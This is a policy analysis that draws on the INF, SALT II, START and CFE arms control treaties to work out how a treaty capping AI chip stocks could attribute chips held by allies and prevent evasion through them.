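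The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, when the American missiles began to arrive, and returned in March 1985. In October 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed to cut the SS-20s to the combined British and French total, let the United States keep 100 cruise missiles, and hold separate talks with London and Paris, according to the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks* (1986). In January 1986 he appeared to drop the demand for compensation and accept parity between the superpowers rather than between the blocs.

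Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on December 8, 1987. It eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers but did not limit British or French forces. In its *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988), the White House told the Senate that the United States had refused to count them "as though they were forces of the United States".

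NATO's success in keeping British and French weapons out of the count is a weaker precedent for chips than it looks. Britain's missiles were all at sea, so a treaty on ground-launched missiles would not have covered them anyway. Geiger's *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option* estimates that the treaty removed only about 3 percent of the world's nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union kept many other weapons that could reach London and Paris, so it could safely drop its claim. A ceiling on all advanced chips would leave China no comparable reserve.

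### Britain's American missiles

Britain built its own submarines and warheads but bought its Polaris missiles from the United States, and in the 1980s it was arranging to replace them with American Trident missiles. France built its own missiles. The Soviet Union wanted to count both countries' missiles, so American manufacture was not its reason for counting a missile.

The Trident purchase gave Washington power over Britain's future force, though it did not let an American president order a British submarine to fire. Gorbachev's January 1986 proposal would have stopped the United States from transferring strategic or medium-range missiles to other countries, and British diplomats thought this would include Trident. At the Reykjavik summit that October, which Britain did not attend, Reagan came close to agreeing to eliminate all ballistic missiles by 2000, which would have put the British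 force at risk. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher went to Washington in November and got a public assurance about Trident.

As with missiles, supplying AI chips is different from using them. An ally that depends on Nvidia for its next data center is in roughly the position Britain was in while it waited for Trident. The dependence takes effect sooner with chips, because a leading AI chip becomes outdated within a few years, while a submarine missile can serve for decades. But being able to refuse the next shipment does not let the United States train a model on chips that a British company already has.

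### German missiles with American warheads

West Germany's Pershing IA missiles were a harder case. West Germany owned 72 of them, with a range of about 750 kilometers, but the United States always kept control and custody of the nuclear warheads, so neither government could use them as nuclear weapons without the other.

In late April 1987, the Soviet delegation demanded that the treaty cover these missiles. Washington answered that they belonged to West Germany and that the talks covered only American and Soviet systems. Moscow replied that it was mainly concerned about the warheads, according to Time. In July, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, complained to his West German counterpart, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, that the two allies were passing responsibility back and forth. The Americans said that the missiles were German, and the Germans said that the warheads were American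 and that Bonn was not a party to the talks.

The American position was consistent with the treaty's unit of account, which was missiles and launchers instead of warheads. But it meant that the treaty, which listed the Pershing IA among the American types to be eliminated, did not cover identical missiles owned by West Germany.

The solution came from outside the negotiations, when the Soviet ambassador called on Genscher on August 18 and suggested that Bonn take the initiative itself. Eight days later, Chancellor Helmut Kohl announced that West Germany would dismantle the missiles if the treaty took effect and the superpowers carried it out. In a statement that day, the White House supported him but insisted that the missiles had never been a matter for American-Soviet talks (Reagan Library, 1987). A week later, the State Department said it would withdraw the warheads once Bonn scrapped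 the missiles but would not negotiate the withdrawal with Moscow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Would Remove Warheads on Pershings* (1987).

The negotiators nevertheless covered the warheads in the treaty without mentioning West Germany. Under the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (FAS, 1987), the superpowers would finish destroying their own missiles 15 days before the end of the three-year elimination period, which would meet Kohl's condition. During the last 15 days, each party would bring home and eliminate any reentry vehicles (the parts that carry warheads through the atmosphere) that a "unilateral decision" had released from "existing programs of cooperation". The owner could remove the nuclear device first, so the parties had to destroy only the casing.

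West Germany's promise was a national policy that did not legally bind the United States or the Soviet Union. The American duty applied to whatever West Germany released under that policy. West Germany, and then the united Germany, sent the missiles to the United States for destruction between April 1990 and the fall of 1991.

The 1987 outcomes followed ownership of the missile more closely than its manufacture, its location or control of its warhead:

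| Missile | Owner | Missile builder | Holder of the warheads | Outcome in 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pershing II in West Germany | United States | United States | United States | Eliminated as American |
| Polaris | Britain | United States | Britain | Left out |
| French missiles | France | France | France | Left out |
| West German Pershing IA | West Germany | United States | United States | Missile left out; American reentry vehicle withdrawn and eliminated |

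A similar split could arise if a German company owned a cluster of chips but only an American company had administrative access to it. The owner rule would count the chips toward Germany. The parties could follow the 1987 method and leave the chips out of the American total, but require the United States to end its company's access. That would address the American role without making Germany a party to the agreement.

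The method would be harder to use with a ceiling on chips. One promise and one date were enough for the Pershing IAs because they were due to leave service in the early 1990s anyway and all sides were working toward zero missiles. A company with a growing data center would keep buying chips and changing contracts, so the parties would have to decide repeatedly which chips its American partner could use.

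### Should allies share one total?

A bloc total would combine the chips of several states under one ceiling. The parties would need to settle the attribution rule before adopting a bloc total, because the rule determines how many chips count as allied. An American company's data center in Britain counts as British under the host rule but American under the controller rule. Under the controller rule, a bloc total would therefore add only the chips that allied companies control.

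Suppose the United States and China each have a ceiling of 10 million H100-equivalents. Companies in countries allied with the United States control another 3 million, and companies in China's partner countries control another 500,000. With separate national accounts, the American group could reach 13 million and the Chinese group 10.5 million. If the ceiling applied to each group instead, the United States could have 7 million and China 9.5 million.

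The strongest reason to count allies' chips in the American total is that allies can share computing power much more easily than nuclear weapons. An American AI company can rent a French data center for an afternoon, but the United States could not borrow a French missile. Chinese officials could therefore see a large allied stock of chips as an American reserve, even if American companies were not using it at the time of the count.

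Yet the United States cannot order a Japanese company to turn off its chips. If Japan added 1 million H100-equivalents under the shared ceiling, American companies might have to give up as many to keep the United States in compliance. Allied companies also compete with American ones, so a French company that trains its own model on its own chips may take customers from an American company instead of adding to American capabilities.

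Choosing each bloc's members would also be difficult. Grouping countries by defense treaty would add Japan, South Korea and most of Europe to the American side but little to China's, whose only formal defense treaty is with North Korea. Grouping them by chip supply would put nearly every country with Nvidia hardware on the American side, including some that cooperate closely with China. If the parties used business contracts, one country could have companies in both blocs.

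Semenov's formula is a looser alternative. The United States could keep its own ceiling, and China could add one chip for every chip that American allies added after signature. Washington would not have to restrain its allies, but, as with any higher ceiling for China, the result would be more chips worldwide. An additional 1 million in Japan would permit another 1 million in China.

Separate ceilings for the allies would avoid this, but the allies might refuse them. Gorbachev proposed direct talks with Britain in 1985. The American adviser Paul Nitze later suggested that Britain and France could join multilateral talks once the superpowers had halved their strategic arsenals, but both allies strongly opposed the idea. Smaller AI powers could likewise ask why they should accept limits before the United States and China had made large cuts.

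On balance, separate accounts seem the better default for allies that accept their own ceilings. An ally without a ceiling is a more serious problem, because it could add chips without limit while American companies still had access to them. Compensation for China would then be easier to justify, at least for the chips that American companies could readily use.

### Evidence of independent control

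An alliance is poor evidence of who controls a chip. Better evidence would be whose employees assign its work, which companies have reserved its capacity, and whether the United States has a right to take it over in an emergency. An ally that had promised its data centers to the United States in a crisis, much as Britain assigned its Polaris force to NATO, would have a weaker claim to a separate account than one that had only bought American hardware.

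The power to use a chip should count for more than the power to disable it. If an American supplier could remotely disable a British company's cluster, the company would not have full operational control, but the supplier still could not train a model there. China would have reason to worry if Washington could demand access by threatening a shutdown. A right to disable the chips only after a treaty violation would be less troubling than a right to do so at will.

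The parties could use lease contracts to divide a company's chips between countries. If a British company has 400,000 H100-equivalents and leases 100,000 of them exclusively to an American company for three years, the parties might count 300,000 toward Britain and 100,000 toward the United States. Both countries would have to apply the same rule to long leases and agree on the minimum length of a lease that qualifies.

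A government's claim that it decides independently should count for little by itself. Kohl surprised Washington by announcing the end of the Pershing IAs without consulting his NATO allies. But Geiger also reports that West German diplomats had found it "blatantly obvious" that the American delegation wanted Bonn to solve the problem. A government can legally make a decision itself and still do so after heavy pressure from an ally. For chips, a record of allied companies refusing American requests for capacity and continuing to operate afterward would be more convincing than a statement that they were free to refuse.

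## Promises not to evade a limit through allies: SALT II and AI chips

A government that has reached its ceiling can still gain from equipment that counts toward an ally's total or nobody's. The superpowers tried two kinds of promise to prevent this. A transfer ban forbids a specific act, such as giving a missile to another state, and to apply it the parties need only establish that the act took place. A non-circumvention clause forbids a party to defeat the limits through other states or by other means, without listing the acts that would do so. It can cover methods nobody foresaw, but the parties must agree on what counts as circumvention, which the superpowers failed to do in the 1970s.

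### The ban in the ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 limited defenses against long-range missiles to two sites in each country, later one, with at most 100 interceptor missiles per site. In Article IX, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the treaty, each party promised not to transfer ABM systems or their components to other states and not to deploy them "outside its national territory".

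The United States could have stationed its own interceptors in Britain if only transfers had been banned, or given them to the British if only deployment abroad had been banned. In practice the deployment ban added little, since Article III already confined each party's systems to an area around its capital and another around a field of missile silos. An agreed statement extended the transfer ban to blueprints and technical descriptions for building such systems.

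Article IX was easy for both governments to accept. ABM systems had no civilian customers, and the treaty allowed so few that neither party had many to spare. Offensive missiles were different because British submarines already carried American ones. In April 1972, the American delegation stated for the record that Article IX set no precedent for offensive weapons, whose transfer it considered more complicated.

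### Two Soviet articles and one compromise

Moscow nevertheless wanted similar promises in SALT II. The joint draft of November 13, 1975, attached to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*, has separate articles on non-circumvention and non-transfer. Brackets mark both as Soviet proposals that the United States had not accepted.

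Under the Soviet Article XIII, neither party would take actions that could lead to the agreement "being weakened or circumvented" through third states or in any other way. Under Article XIV, neither would transfer strategic offensive arms to other states or help them develop such arms, in particular by supplying components, technical descriptions or blueprints.

An American sale of long-range missiles to Britain would have broken Article XIV, whatever the reason. Sending more American fighter-bombers to West Germany would not have broken it, because the United States would have kept the aircraft, but Moscow could have said that the deployment weakened the agreement and so violated Article XIII.

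Soviet negotiators clearly had the fighter-bombers in mind. In connection with the article, Semenov also asked the United States to state that it would not build up nuclear systems located within range of Soviet territory and would take measures to reduce them. Brezhnev had agreed at Vladivostok to leave forward-based systems out of the count, nine months before the Soviet side proposed its revised wording in August 1975. A broad enough non-circumvention clause would have let Moscow raise those systems again as a compliance issue.

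The United States wanted neither article, and the American paper attached to the draft proposed deleting both. It also proposed postponing the issues they covered, along with the Backfire bomber and the shorter-range cruise missiles, so that the parties could sign what they had already settled.

The 1979 treaty was a compromise. Article XII, in the American Presidency Project's text, obliges each party not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner". The Soviet Union got a general clause that mentioned other states, while the United States got the transfer ban removed, along with the wording about actions that "could lead to" a weakening of the agreement. Removing that wording narrowed the obligation, because almost any military move by an ally's protector could weaken a treaty, whereas circumventing one suggests a deliberate way around it.

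The parties did not define "circumvent" in Article XII. The Federation of American Scientists' copy of the SALT II treaty (1979) prints agreed statements and common understandings beneath the articles they explain. These specify, for example, that a "significant increase" in test launchers means 15 percent or more, but none appears under Article XII.

### Cruise missiles for the allies

The missing definition mattered most for cruise missiles. Until the end of 1981, a protocol to the treaty barred both parties from deploying land- and sea-based cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometers. Several West European governments hoped to buy such missiles or the technology to make them. Manfred Wörner, chairman of the West German parliament's defense committee, wanted NATO to use cruise missiles to help stop a Soviet conventional attack.

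The Heritage Foundation's *European Reactions to SALT II* (1979) describes two fears. The first fear was that a temporary limit would become permanent, because Moscow could make its renewal a condition of further talks. The West German politician Kurt Birrenbach accepted that the option to acquire the missiles would remain open in theory after three years, but called this "a highly doubtful prospect". The second fear was that Moscow would use the non-circumvention clause to object to any sale, even after the protocol had expired.

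Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told the Senate in November 1977 that any agreement must leave the United States and its allies at least as strong, relative to the Soviet Union, as they would be without one (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Briefings on SALT Negotiations*, 1978). A treaty that cut the allies off from cruise missiles would have been hard to defend by that standard. In December, Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured NATO ministers that the United States had made no commitment to withhold the technology and that the protocol's limits would expire with it. Vance promised to consult the allies more fully. Dietl's *Beyond Parity* describes the Carter years as the period when the allies began to shape American arms control policy.

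The reassurance lost its effect during 1978, and in June 1979 the United States gave NATO a formal interpretation. Under this interpretation, Article XII only stated a duty that every party to a treaty already has. It did not add to the specific limits or change existing patterns of cooperation with allies. The United States would decide on future requests for weapons case by case.

The Soviets reportedly held that supplying cruise missiles or their technology in any form would be circumvention. This account comes from a Heritage Foundation report that relied partly on Paul Nitze, who was then campaigning against the treaty, so it may make the Soviet position sound firmer than it was. It is consistent with the 1975 draft, in which Moscow asked for a ban on transferring components and blueprints. But Moscow later accepted a treaty without that ban, which made it harder to argue that the general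 clause on circumvention contained one.

The disagreement became public over different missiles in January 1984, when Moscow accused Washington of circumventing SALT II soon after the first Pershing IIs and American cruise missiles had arrived in Western Europe. The treaty had never entered into force, but both governments had said they would observe it, according to the Aerospace Corporation's history of SALT II (2021). The missiles did not exceed any ceiling, because they were too short-range to count as ICBMs under the treaty and the protocol had expired. The Soviet complaint was at least arguable if Article XII protected the balance that the limits were supposed to create, but it failed if the article added nothing to the specific limits, as Washington maintained. Washington rejected the complaint, and no outside body had the authority to settle the dispute.

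### How START protected existing cooperation

When the superpowers signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) in July 1991, they accepted a ban that the United States had refused in the 1970s. An agreed statement barred them from transferring the treaty's strategic offensive arms to third states, but exempted "patterns of cooperation" between a party and a third state that already existed at signing.

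New START, the American-Russian treaty of 2010, contains both the ban and the exemption in Article XIII. Article IV prohibits basing such arms outside national territory. Both treaties also barred the parties from taking on conflicting international obligations, but neither repeated SALT II's general promise not to evade its limits.

The exemption let Britain buy Trident II missiles, as arranged in 1982. Trident II was a strategic offensive arm under START I, so without the exemption the sale would have violated the treaty. The first British submarine to carry it went on patrol in December 1994, the month START I entered into force. The missiles aboard British submarines did not count toward the American limits, although Britain draws them from a stock the US Navy maintains in Georgia.

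The exemption protected an existing supply relationship and set no numerical limit on it. Britain could replace Polaris with Trident, which had a longer range and greater accuracy, because the United States already supplied its missiles. Japan had no such arrangement, so it could not have started buying Tridents under the exemption.

### Four ways around a ceiling on chips

Suppose the United States has reached a ceiling of 10 million H100-equivalents, and Britain has no ceiling. An American AI company wants to use another 100,000. It has at least four options.

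It could ship 100,000 chips from Texas to its own data center in Britain and replace them with new ones. It could sell 100,000 chips to a British company and rent them back without moving them. It could have a British subsidiary build a new data center in Britain instead of expanding in Texas. Or it could buy remote access to chips that a British company already owns and runs in Britain.

A transfer ban for chips would have to cover companies, because companies own most of the chips. This section assumes a ban that prohibits anyone in the United States from transferring ownership of chips to a foreign government or to a company with a foreign ultimate parent. A separate ban, like the other half of Article IX, would stop American companies from placing chips abroad.

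| Act | Attribution rules that leave the 100,000 chips out of the American total | Does a transfer ban catch it? | Does a ban on placing chips abroad catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship chips to the company's own British site | Host | No | Yes |
| Sell chips to a British company and rent them back in Texas | Owner, controller | Yes | No |
| Build in Britain through a subsidiary | Host, owner | No | Yes |
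| Buy remote access to a British company's chips | Host, owner, controller | No | No |

The transfer ban covers only the sale. It would also cover the shipment if the British government or a British company took ownership of the chips on arrival, but a company that moves its own chips has not transferred them to anyone. If the treaty's only two promises are the transfer ban and a general clause, the general clause has to cover the shipment, the new building and the remote access.

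A ban on transfers is especially hard to apply to new construction, because a manufacturer in Taiwan can send new chips straight to Britain without anything leaving the United States. A ban on placing chips abroad would cover this, but it would also stop American cloud companies from using nearby data centers to serve foreign customers, which they do for ordinary commercial reasons.

Neither ban covers remote access, because the chips stay in place and keep the same owner. The parties could add a third ban for it. One US export rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, already requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, 2026). But a treaty ban on all foreign access would prohibit much harmless business, including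 an American student's use of a British server.

The user rule would count the chips toward the United States in all four cases, but a general clause may still be needed because the rule can be evaded in another way. An American cloud company could rent chips in Texas to a British company, which would move them to Britain's total, and the British company could use them to train a model for an American company. Neither ban would prohibit this.

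A full transfer ban would do far more damage to the chip trade than Article IX did to missile defense. Nvidia sells chips worldwide, and every sale from the United States to a foreign company would be a violation. The Soviet language about blueprints would do even more damage. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but has them made largely in Taiwan, so a ban on sending technical descriptions abroad would stop production of chips that the treaty allows. A narrower ban on selling chips and renting them back would be easier to accept, and the general clause could cover other forms of evasion.

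### A model clause and two ways to read it

A short clause for a treaty that uses the host rule might run as follows:

> No party shall use another state, a company or any other arrangement to give its companies more computing power than its ceiling allows. Chips abroad that those companies already use are exempt, up to the quantities in the annex.

This draft is ambiguous in the same way as Article XII. It could prohibit only arrangements made to get around the ceiling (a purpose test), or any arrangement that leaves the companies with too much computing power, whatever the motive (an effect test).

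To apply the effect test, the parties could add the chips on American territory to the chips abroad that American companies use under contracts longer than 90 days. If there are 10 million chips at home, which is the ceiling, and the annex lists 4 million abroad, the combined figure may reach 14 million.

In the simplest case, an American company cancels an expansion in Texas the week after the United States reaches its ceiling and orders the same 100,000 H100-equivalents for its own use in Britain. The combined figure rises to 14.1 million, so the arrangement fails the effect test. Given the timing, it probably also fails the purpose test.

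The tests give different results if the company had chosen Britain two years earlier because electricity was cheaper there. The combined figure is still 14.1 million, but nobody was trying to evade the limit. The purpose test would let the United States keep the extra chips, and China would have good reason to feel cheated, since it faces the same computing power either way.

They diverge in the other direction if the United States has only 9.5 million chips and the company moves 100,000 of them to Britain to make room to expand in Texas later. The combined figure stays at 13.5 million. The company plans to evade the ceiling but has not yet benefited.

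An effect test seems the better choice for large arrangements. Evidence of purpose would be in the company's emails and board papers, which Chinese inspectors would be unlikely to see, and companies quickly learn not to put such evidence in writing. A company can also nearly always give a legitimate reason to build abroad, such as tax, faster connections for local customers or an export quota. A purpose test might still be useful against arrangements that the formula misses, such as a series of 89-day contracts with the same supplier.

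The parties should acknowledge at the outset that the effect test adds something close to a user rule to the host rule. American negotiators who had insisted on the host rule to keep foreign data centers out of the count would see the clause bring those data centers back in, much as they saw the Soviet Article XIII bring back forward-based systems. They would probably respond as they did in 1979, by telling their allies that the clause added nothing. The parties therefore need to write the formula into the treaty. If they cannot agree on one, a general clause is likely to hide the disagreement until the first large data center is built.

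The formula also needs better data than the host rule, because someone must report who uses the chips abroad. The parties could limit the work by examining only arrangements above a threshold, say 20,000 H100-equivalents. They could also add together contracts between related companies, so that nobody can split one large lease into ten small ones to stay under the threshold.

The annex allows existing arrangements for chips to continue, as the exemption for patterns of cooperation did for Trident, but it also sets numerical limits. Without those limits, an American cloud company with 100,000 H100-equivalents in Britain could replace them with a million and describe this as its existing pattern. Because the annex counts in H100-equivalents, the company can install newer machines as long as their combined performance stays within the listed quantity.

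If a treaty exempts existing arrangements, companies have a reason to sign contracts before the cutoff. A missile purchase takes years to arrange, but a cloud company could reserve a great deal of foreign capacity in the last month of negotiations. The parties could choose an earlier cutoff, such as the day they announced the talks, and exempt only chips already running on that date.

They would also need a way to settle disputes. Under SALT II, a joint commission could discuss compliance questions and ambiguous situations, but the two governments would still have had to agree on the answer. A chip treaty might count disputed capacity toward the accused government's total after 90 days without agreement, until the two sides or an arbitrator decided otherwise. The accused government would then have no reason to stall. The accuser might dispute everything, so the treaty would have to limit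 how many chips either side could challenge at one time.

### Hosts that have not joined

None of these clauses would bind Britain unless it joined the treaty. Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent, and Article 35 requires consent to an obligation to be express and in writing. The United States and China could not by themselves require Britain to admit inspectors, report its chips or turn away American customers, just as the United States and the Soviet Union could not limit British submarines in 1972.

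Governments can make promises about their own conduct and that of their companies. An American company takes part in each of the four acts, so the US government could require American companies to report the chips they own or rent in Britain and to stay within a limit. It would not need Britain's consent, although British privacy or commercial law might restrict what a subsidiary could disclose.

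Washington could also promise to attach conditions to exports. A British buyer might get advanced chips only if it agreed to report their location and not to rent more than a certain share to American AI companies. These conditions would bind the buyer through its contract and the export license, without creating any treaty obligation for the British government. The method works as long as buyers can't get equally good chips from a country outside the agreement.

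Another option is to rely entirely on the counting rule. The United States could agree that any chips its companies use in a country outside the treaty will count toward the American total, even though chips in participating countries count toward their hosts' totals. Britain would not have to do anything, and American companies would have less reason to prefer hosts that stayed out. Because the attribution rule would be mixed, if Britain later joined, the parties would have to move the chips from the American total to the British total on the same day.

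Inspections require the host's consent, but a host can consent without accepting a ceiling itself. The INF Treaty had only two parties, yet Soviet inspectors needed access to American missile bases in Britain, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. These five NATO countries consented in a separate agreement with the United States in December 1987. A country that hosts American data centers could sign a similar agreement covering only the buildings American companies use, so that its own companies' chips would be neither inspected nor counted.

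Washington should not promise a result that depends on someone else. If it guaranteed that total British capacity would stay below 2 million H100-equivalents, a decision by a British company could put the United States in violation. Instead, it could promise that once British capacity passed that figure, it would stop American companies from renting capacity there and suspend chip exports to Britain.

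## Counting the same item twice: national and territorial ceilings for armies in Europe

In 1999, thirty states signed an agreement on conventional weapons in Europe that would have counted a tank stationed abroad twice, once toward the state that owned it and once toward the state where it stood. The nuclear treaties had counted a missile toward at most one superpower's total. The 1999 agreement never entered into force, so nobody knows how well the double count would have worked, but its text is detailed enough to apply to examples.

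### Limits by alliance

The 1999 agreement was meant to update the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which NATO's sixteen members and the six remaining members of the Warsaw Pact signed in November 1990. The treaty covered the parties' land in Europe from the Atlantic to the Urals. According to FAS's copy, it allowed each alliance 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armored combat vehicles, 20,000 pieces of artillery, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters.

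The treaty also limited where ground equipment could be, to make a surprise attack harder. Each alliance could have only 7,500 tanks in active units in the innermost of several nested zones, which included Germany and Poland. The limit rose to 10,300 in the next zone, which added countries such as France and Britain. Separately, no single state could have more than 13,300 tanks, about a third of the total for both alliances.

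The members of each alliance divided its allowance among themselves and announced the result. An American tank in Germany counted toward the American share and NATO's total, but not toward Germany's share. If an alliance had no allowance to spare, a member could raise its share only if another member gave up some of its own.

This arrangement was out of date before it took effect, because both the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had dissolved by the time the treaty entered into force in November 1992 (Graef, *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*). The states still carried out the cuts, and Graef estimates that the treaty contributed to the destruction of more than 70,000 pieces of equipment. But Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999 while their tanks still counted toward the eastern total. Boese's *Executive Summary of the Adapted Conventional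 Armed Forces in Europe Treaty* notes that these NATO members had to coordinate changes in their weapons levels with Russia. A bloc total for chips would have the same weakness if a country changed blocs.

### One ceiling for the owner and one for the host

The adaptation agreement replaced the alliance totals and zones with two ceilings for each state. The national ceiling covered all five kinds of equipment that a state owned anywhere in the treaty area. The territorial ceiling covered the tanks, armored vehicles and artillery on a state's land, whoever owned them. OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999) lists the ceilings, including these for tanks:

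| State | National ceiling | Territorial ceiling | Room for foreign tanks if the state keeps its full allowance at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3,444 | 4,704 | 1,260 |
| Italy | 1,267 | 1,642 | 375 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 143 | 143 |
| Poland | 1,730 | 1,730 | 0 |
| United States | 1,812 | None | Not applicable |

The United States had no territorial ceiling because its land is outside the treaty area. For the same reason, an American tank in Texas did not count toward any ceiling.

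Twenty states set their two ceilings equal, according to Boese. Poland could therefore permanently host 100 American tanks only if it kept no more than 1,630 of its own at home. The equal ceilings gave Russia, which opposed NATO's expansion, some assurance that total ground equipment in the new member states would not rise.

Russia also wanted territorial ceilings for aircraft and helicopters. NATO refused because it thought ceilings on such mobile equipment would be impossible to verify.

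### A deployment in both accounts

Suppose Germany had all 3,444 tanks that its national ceiling allowed, all of them at home, and the United States had 1,000 tanks in Germany and none elsewhere in Europe. The German territorial total would be 4,444. If the United States brought another 200 tanks from Texas, its national total would rise to 1,200, well below its ceiling. Germany's national total would stay at 3,444, but its territorial total would rise to 4,644, leaving room for only 60 more tanks.

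If the United States then sold those 200 tanks to Germany, the territorial total would not change, because the tanks would not have moved. But Germany's national total would rise to 3,644, which is 200 above its ceiling. The sale would violate the agreement unless Germany scrapped 200 older tanks or obtained a higher ceiling.

If Britain instead sent 100 tanks from England, its national total would not change, since those tanks were already in the treaty area. Germany's territorial total would reach 4,744, which is 40 above its ceiling. Germany could send 40 of its own tanks abroad, scrap them, or use the rules on temporary deployments.

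A state could also raise a ceiling, but only if one or more others lowered theirs by the same amount. Without unanimous consent, it could add no more than 150 tanks in five years, and many states were limited to fewer. Germany had promised not to raise its territorial ceiling this way in the security conditions of the time. Lowering a ceiling did not by itself entitle another state to raise its own, so unused allowances could be lost permanently.

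### Consent, temporary deployments and reports

The 1990 treaty already barred states from stationing forces in another country without its agreement. The adaptation required either the host's explicit consent, given in advance and still in effect, or a resolution of the United Nations Security Council. A host that let another state use the spare room under its territorial ceiling had to tell all the other parties the maximum number of weapons, the start date and the duration.

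A host could exceed its territorial ceiling by 153 tanks for exercises and temporary deployments. Some states, including Germany and Poland, could exceed theirs by 459 in exceptional circumstances. Poland could thus have had as many as 2,189 tanks on its territory despite its ceiling of 1,730. Boese reports that Russia strongly opposed the higher figure, which was equivalent to two NATO divisions. NATO insisted on it so that its new members would not have a lower status than the old ones.

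If a deployment exceeded the ceiling by more than 153 tanks, the host and the deploying state had to explain it at a conference within seven days. The conference could not stop the deployment. The two states also had to provide regular updates, but the agreement set no time limit on "temporary" deployments.

The reporting rules were stricter. Every three months, each owner had to report how many of its tanks, armored vehicles and artillery pieces were in each country, and each host had to report how many were on its land, including foreign ones. If the United States reported 1,200 tanks in Germany but Germany reported only 1,000 foreign tanks in total, every other party would see the discrepancy. Between these reports, a change of 30 tanks in any country required notice within five working days.

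### Why the adaptation never took effect

All thirty states had to ratify the adaptation. The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry for the *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* shows that only Belarus, Kazakhstan and Russia deposited ratifications. Ukraine also ratified the adaptation but never deposited the document, according to Graef.

Alongside the agreement, Russia promised to withdraw its remaining forces from Georgia and Moldova. NATO's members refused to ratify the agreement until Russia kept those promises, as a British minister confirmed in Hansard's *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty* (2004). In a statement deposited with Russia's ratification in December 2004, the Russian parliament called such reasons "pretexts". It also complained that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which had joined NATO that March, had no limits on the equipment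 they could host. Those states could not join the original treaty because it had no accession clause, which Lachowski (2002), in *The Adapted CFE Treaty and the Admission of the Baltic States*, attributes to its being a deal between two blocs. The adapted treaty would have let them join, so the delay in ratifying it prolonged the lack of limits that worried Russia.

Russia suspended its participation in December 2007, ending inspections and detailed reports. NATO's members stopped carrying out their obligations toward Russia in 2011. Russia withdrew entirely on November 7, 2023, and NATO announced the same day that its members would suspend the treaty for as long as necessary. The American suspension began on December 7, and *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2023) gave Russia's withdrawal and its war against Ukraine as the reasons. Legally, the treaty still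 had 29 parties at the end of 2023, but 19 of them had given formal notice of suspension. The treaty seems unlikely to be revived soon. On December 5, 2026, Yulia Zhdanova, the head of a Russian negotiating delegation, said that talks with the West on conventional arms were unworkable until the parties addressed the causes of the current security crisis (Sputnik Brasil's *Rússia afirma que crise de segurança inviabiliza diálogo sobre armas* (2026)).

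### Political causes and design flaws

The double ceilings were never in force, so the treaty's collapse is poor evidence against them. In its withdrawal notice, Russia cited NATO's enlargement, the failure to ratify the adaptation, and transfers of conventional arms, presumably meaning Western aid to Ukraine. It did not complain that a ceiling had left it too few tanks. Graef traces the failure to a deeper disagreement about Russia's place in Europe, which probably no counting rule would have settled.

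In Georgia, the politics and the treaty's design did overlap. Boese reports that Russia had 481 armored combat vehicles at its bases in Georgia in 1999. Georgia's territorial ceiling for all such vehicles, including Georgia's own, was 220. The Russian deployment would clearly have violated the adapted treaty, and NATO's members wanted Russia to fix the problem before they ratified. A territorial ceiling makes an unwelcome foreign presence easier to prove but can't force the foreign power to withdraw.

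Some of the flaws did come from the design. Because the new limits needed thirty ratifications, a dispute over two small countries could block them for everyone. The ceilings were also loose. NATO's members had 64,091 pieces of equipment in 1999 and a combined allowance of 79,967, so the alliance as a whole would not have had to make any cuts. Limits on location had also caused trouble before. Russia had long objected to special restrictions on equipment in its own border regions, and Lachowski notes that Russia violated the treaty in Chechnya in 1999.

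A chip treaty could avoid the first flaw by entering into force once the United States, China and a few major host countries had ratified it. Loose ceilings are a harder problem, because governments that expect their AI industries to grow will ask for higher limits than they currently need.

### Two ceilings for chips

A national ceiling for chips could follow the owner rule or the controller rule. The controller rule seems better, because under the owner rule an American company could lower the American total by transferring chips to its Irish subsidiary. A territorial ceiling would follow the host rule. The 100,000 H100-equivalents in the Emirati data center from the opening example would then count toward the American national total and the Emirati territorial total, but not toward any Irish or French total.

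Suppose the United States has a national ceiling of 14 million H100-equivalents and has reached it. The UAE has a national ceiling of 300,000, of which its own companies use 250,000, all at home. Its territorial ceiling is 1 million, and 800,000 are already in the country. All these figures are hypothetical. An American company could try to gain computing power in several ways, each involving 100,000 H100-equivalents:

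| Act | American national total | Emirati national total | Emirati territorial total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a new cluster in the UAE | +100,000 | No change | +100,000 | Prohibited, because the United States is at its ceiling |
| Ship chips from Texas to the UAE | No change | No change | +100,000 | Allowed, but the company cannot replace them in Texas |
| Sell chips in the UAE to an Emirati company and rent them back | −100,000 | +100,000 | No change | Prohibited, because the UAE would be 50,000 over its national ceiling |
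| Rent chips that an Emirati company already has | No change | No change | No change | Allowed |

The two ceilings together stop the company from shipping chips abroad to make room for more in Texas, though the national ceiling is the main constraint. The territorial ceiling matters more when a buyer comes from outside the treaty. If the company sold its Emirati cluster to a Swiss company and Switzerland had no ceiling, the chips would no longer count toward any national total, but they would still count toward the UAE's territorial ceiling. A chip would avoid both ceilings only if its controlling company and its location were outside the treaty.

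The totals still don't account for renting, so American companies could use all 250,000 of the Emirati companies' chips without changing any total. This was less of a problem for tanks, because armies don't normally rent them out.

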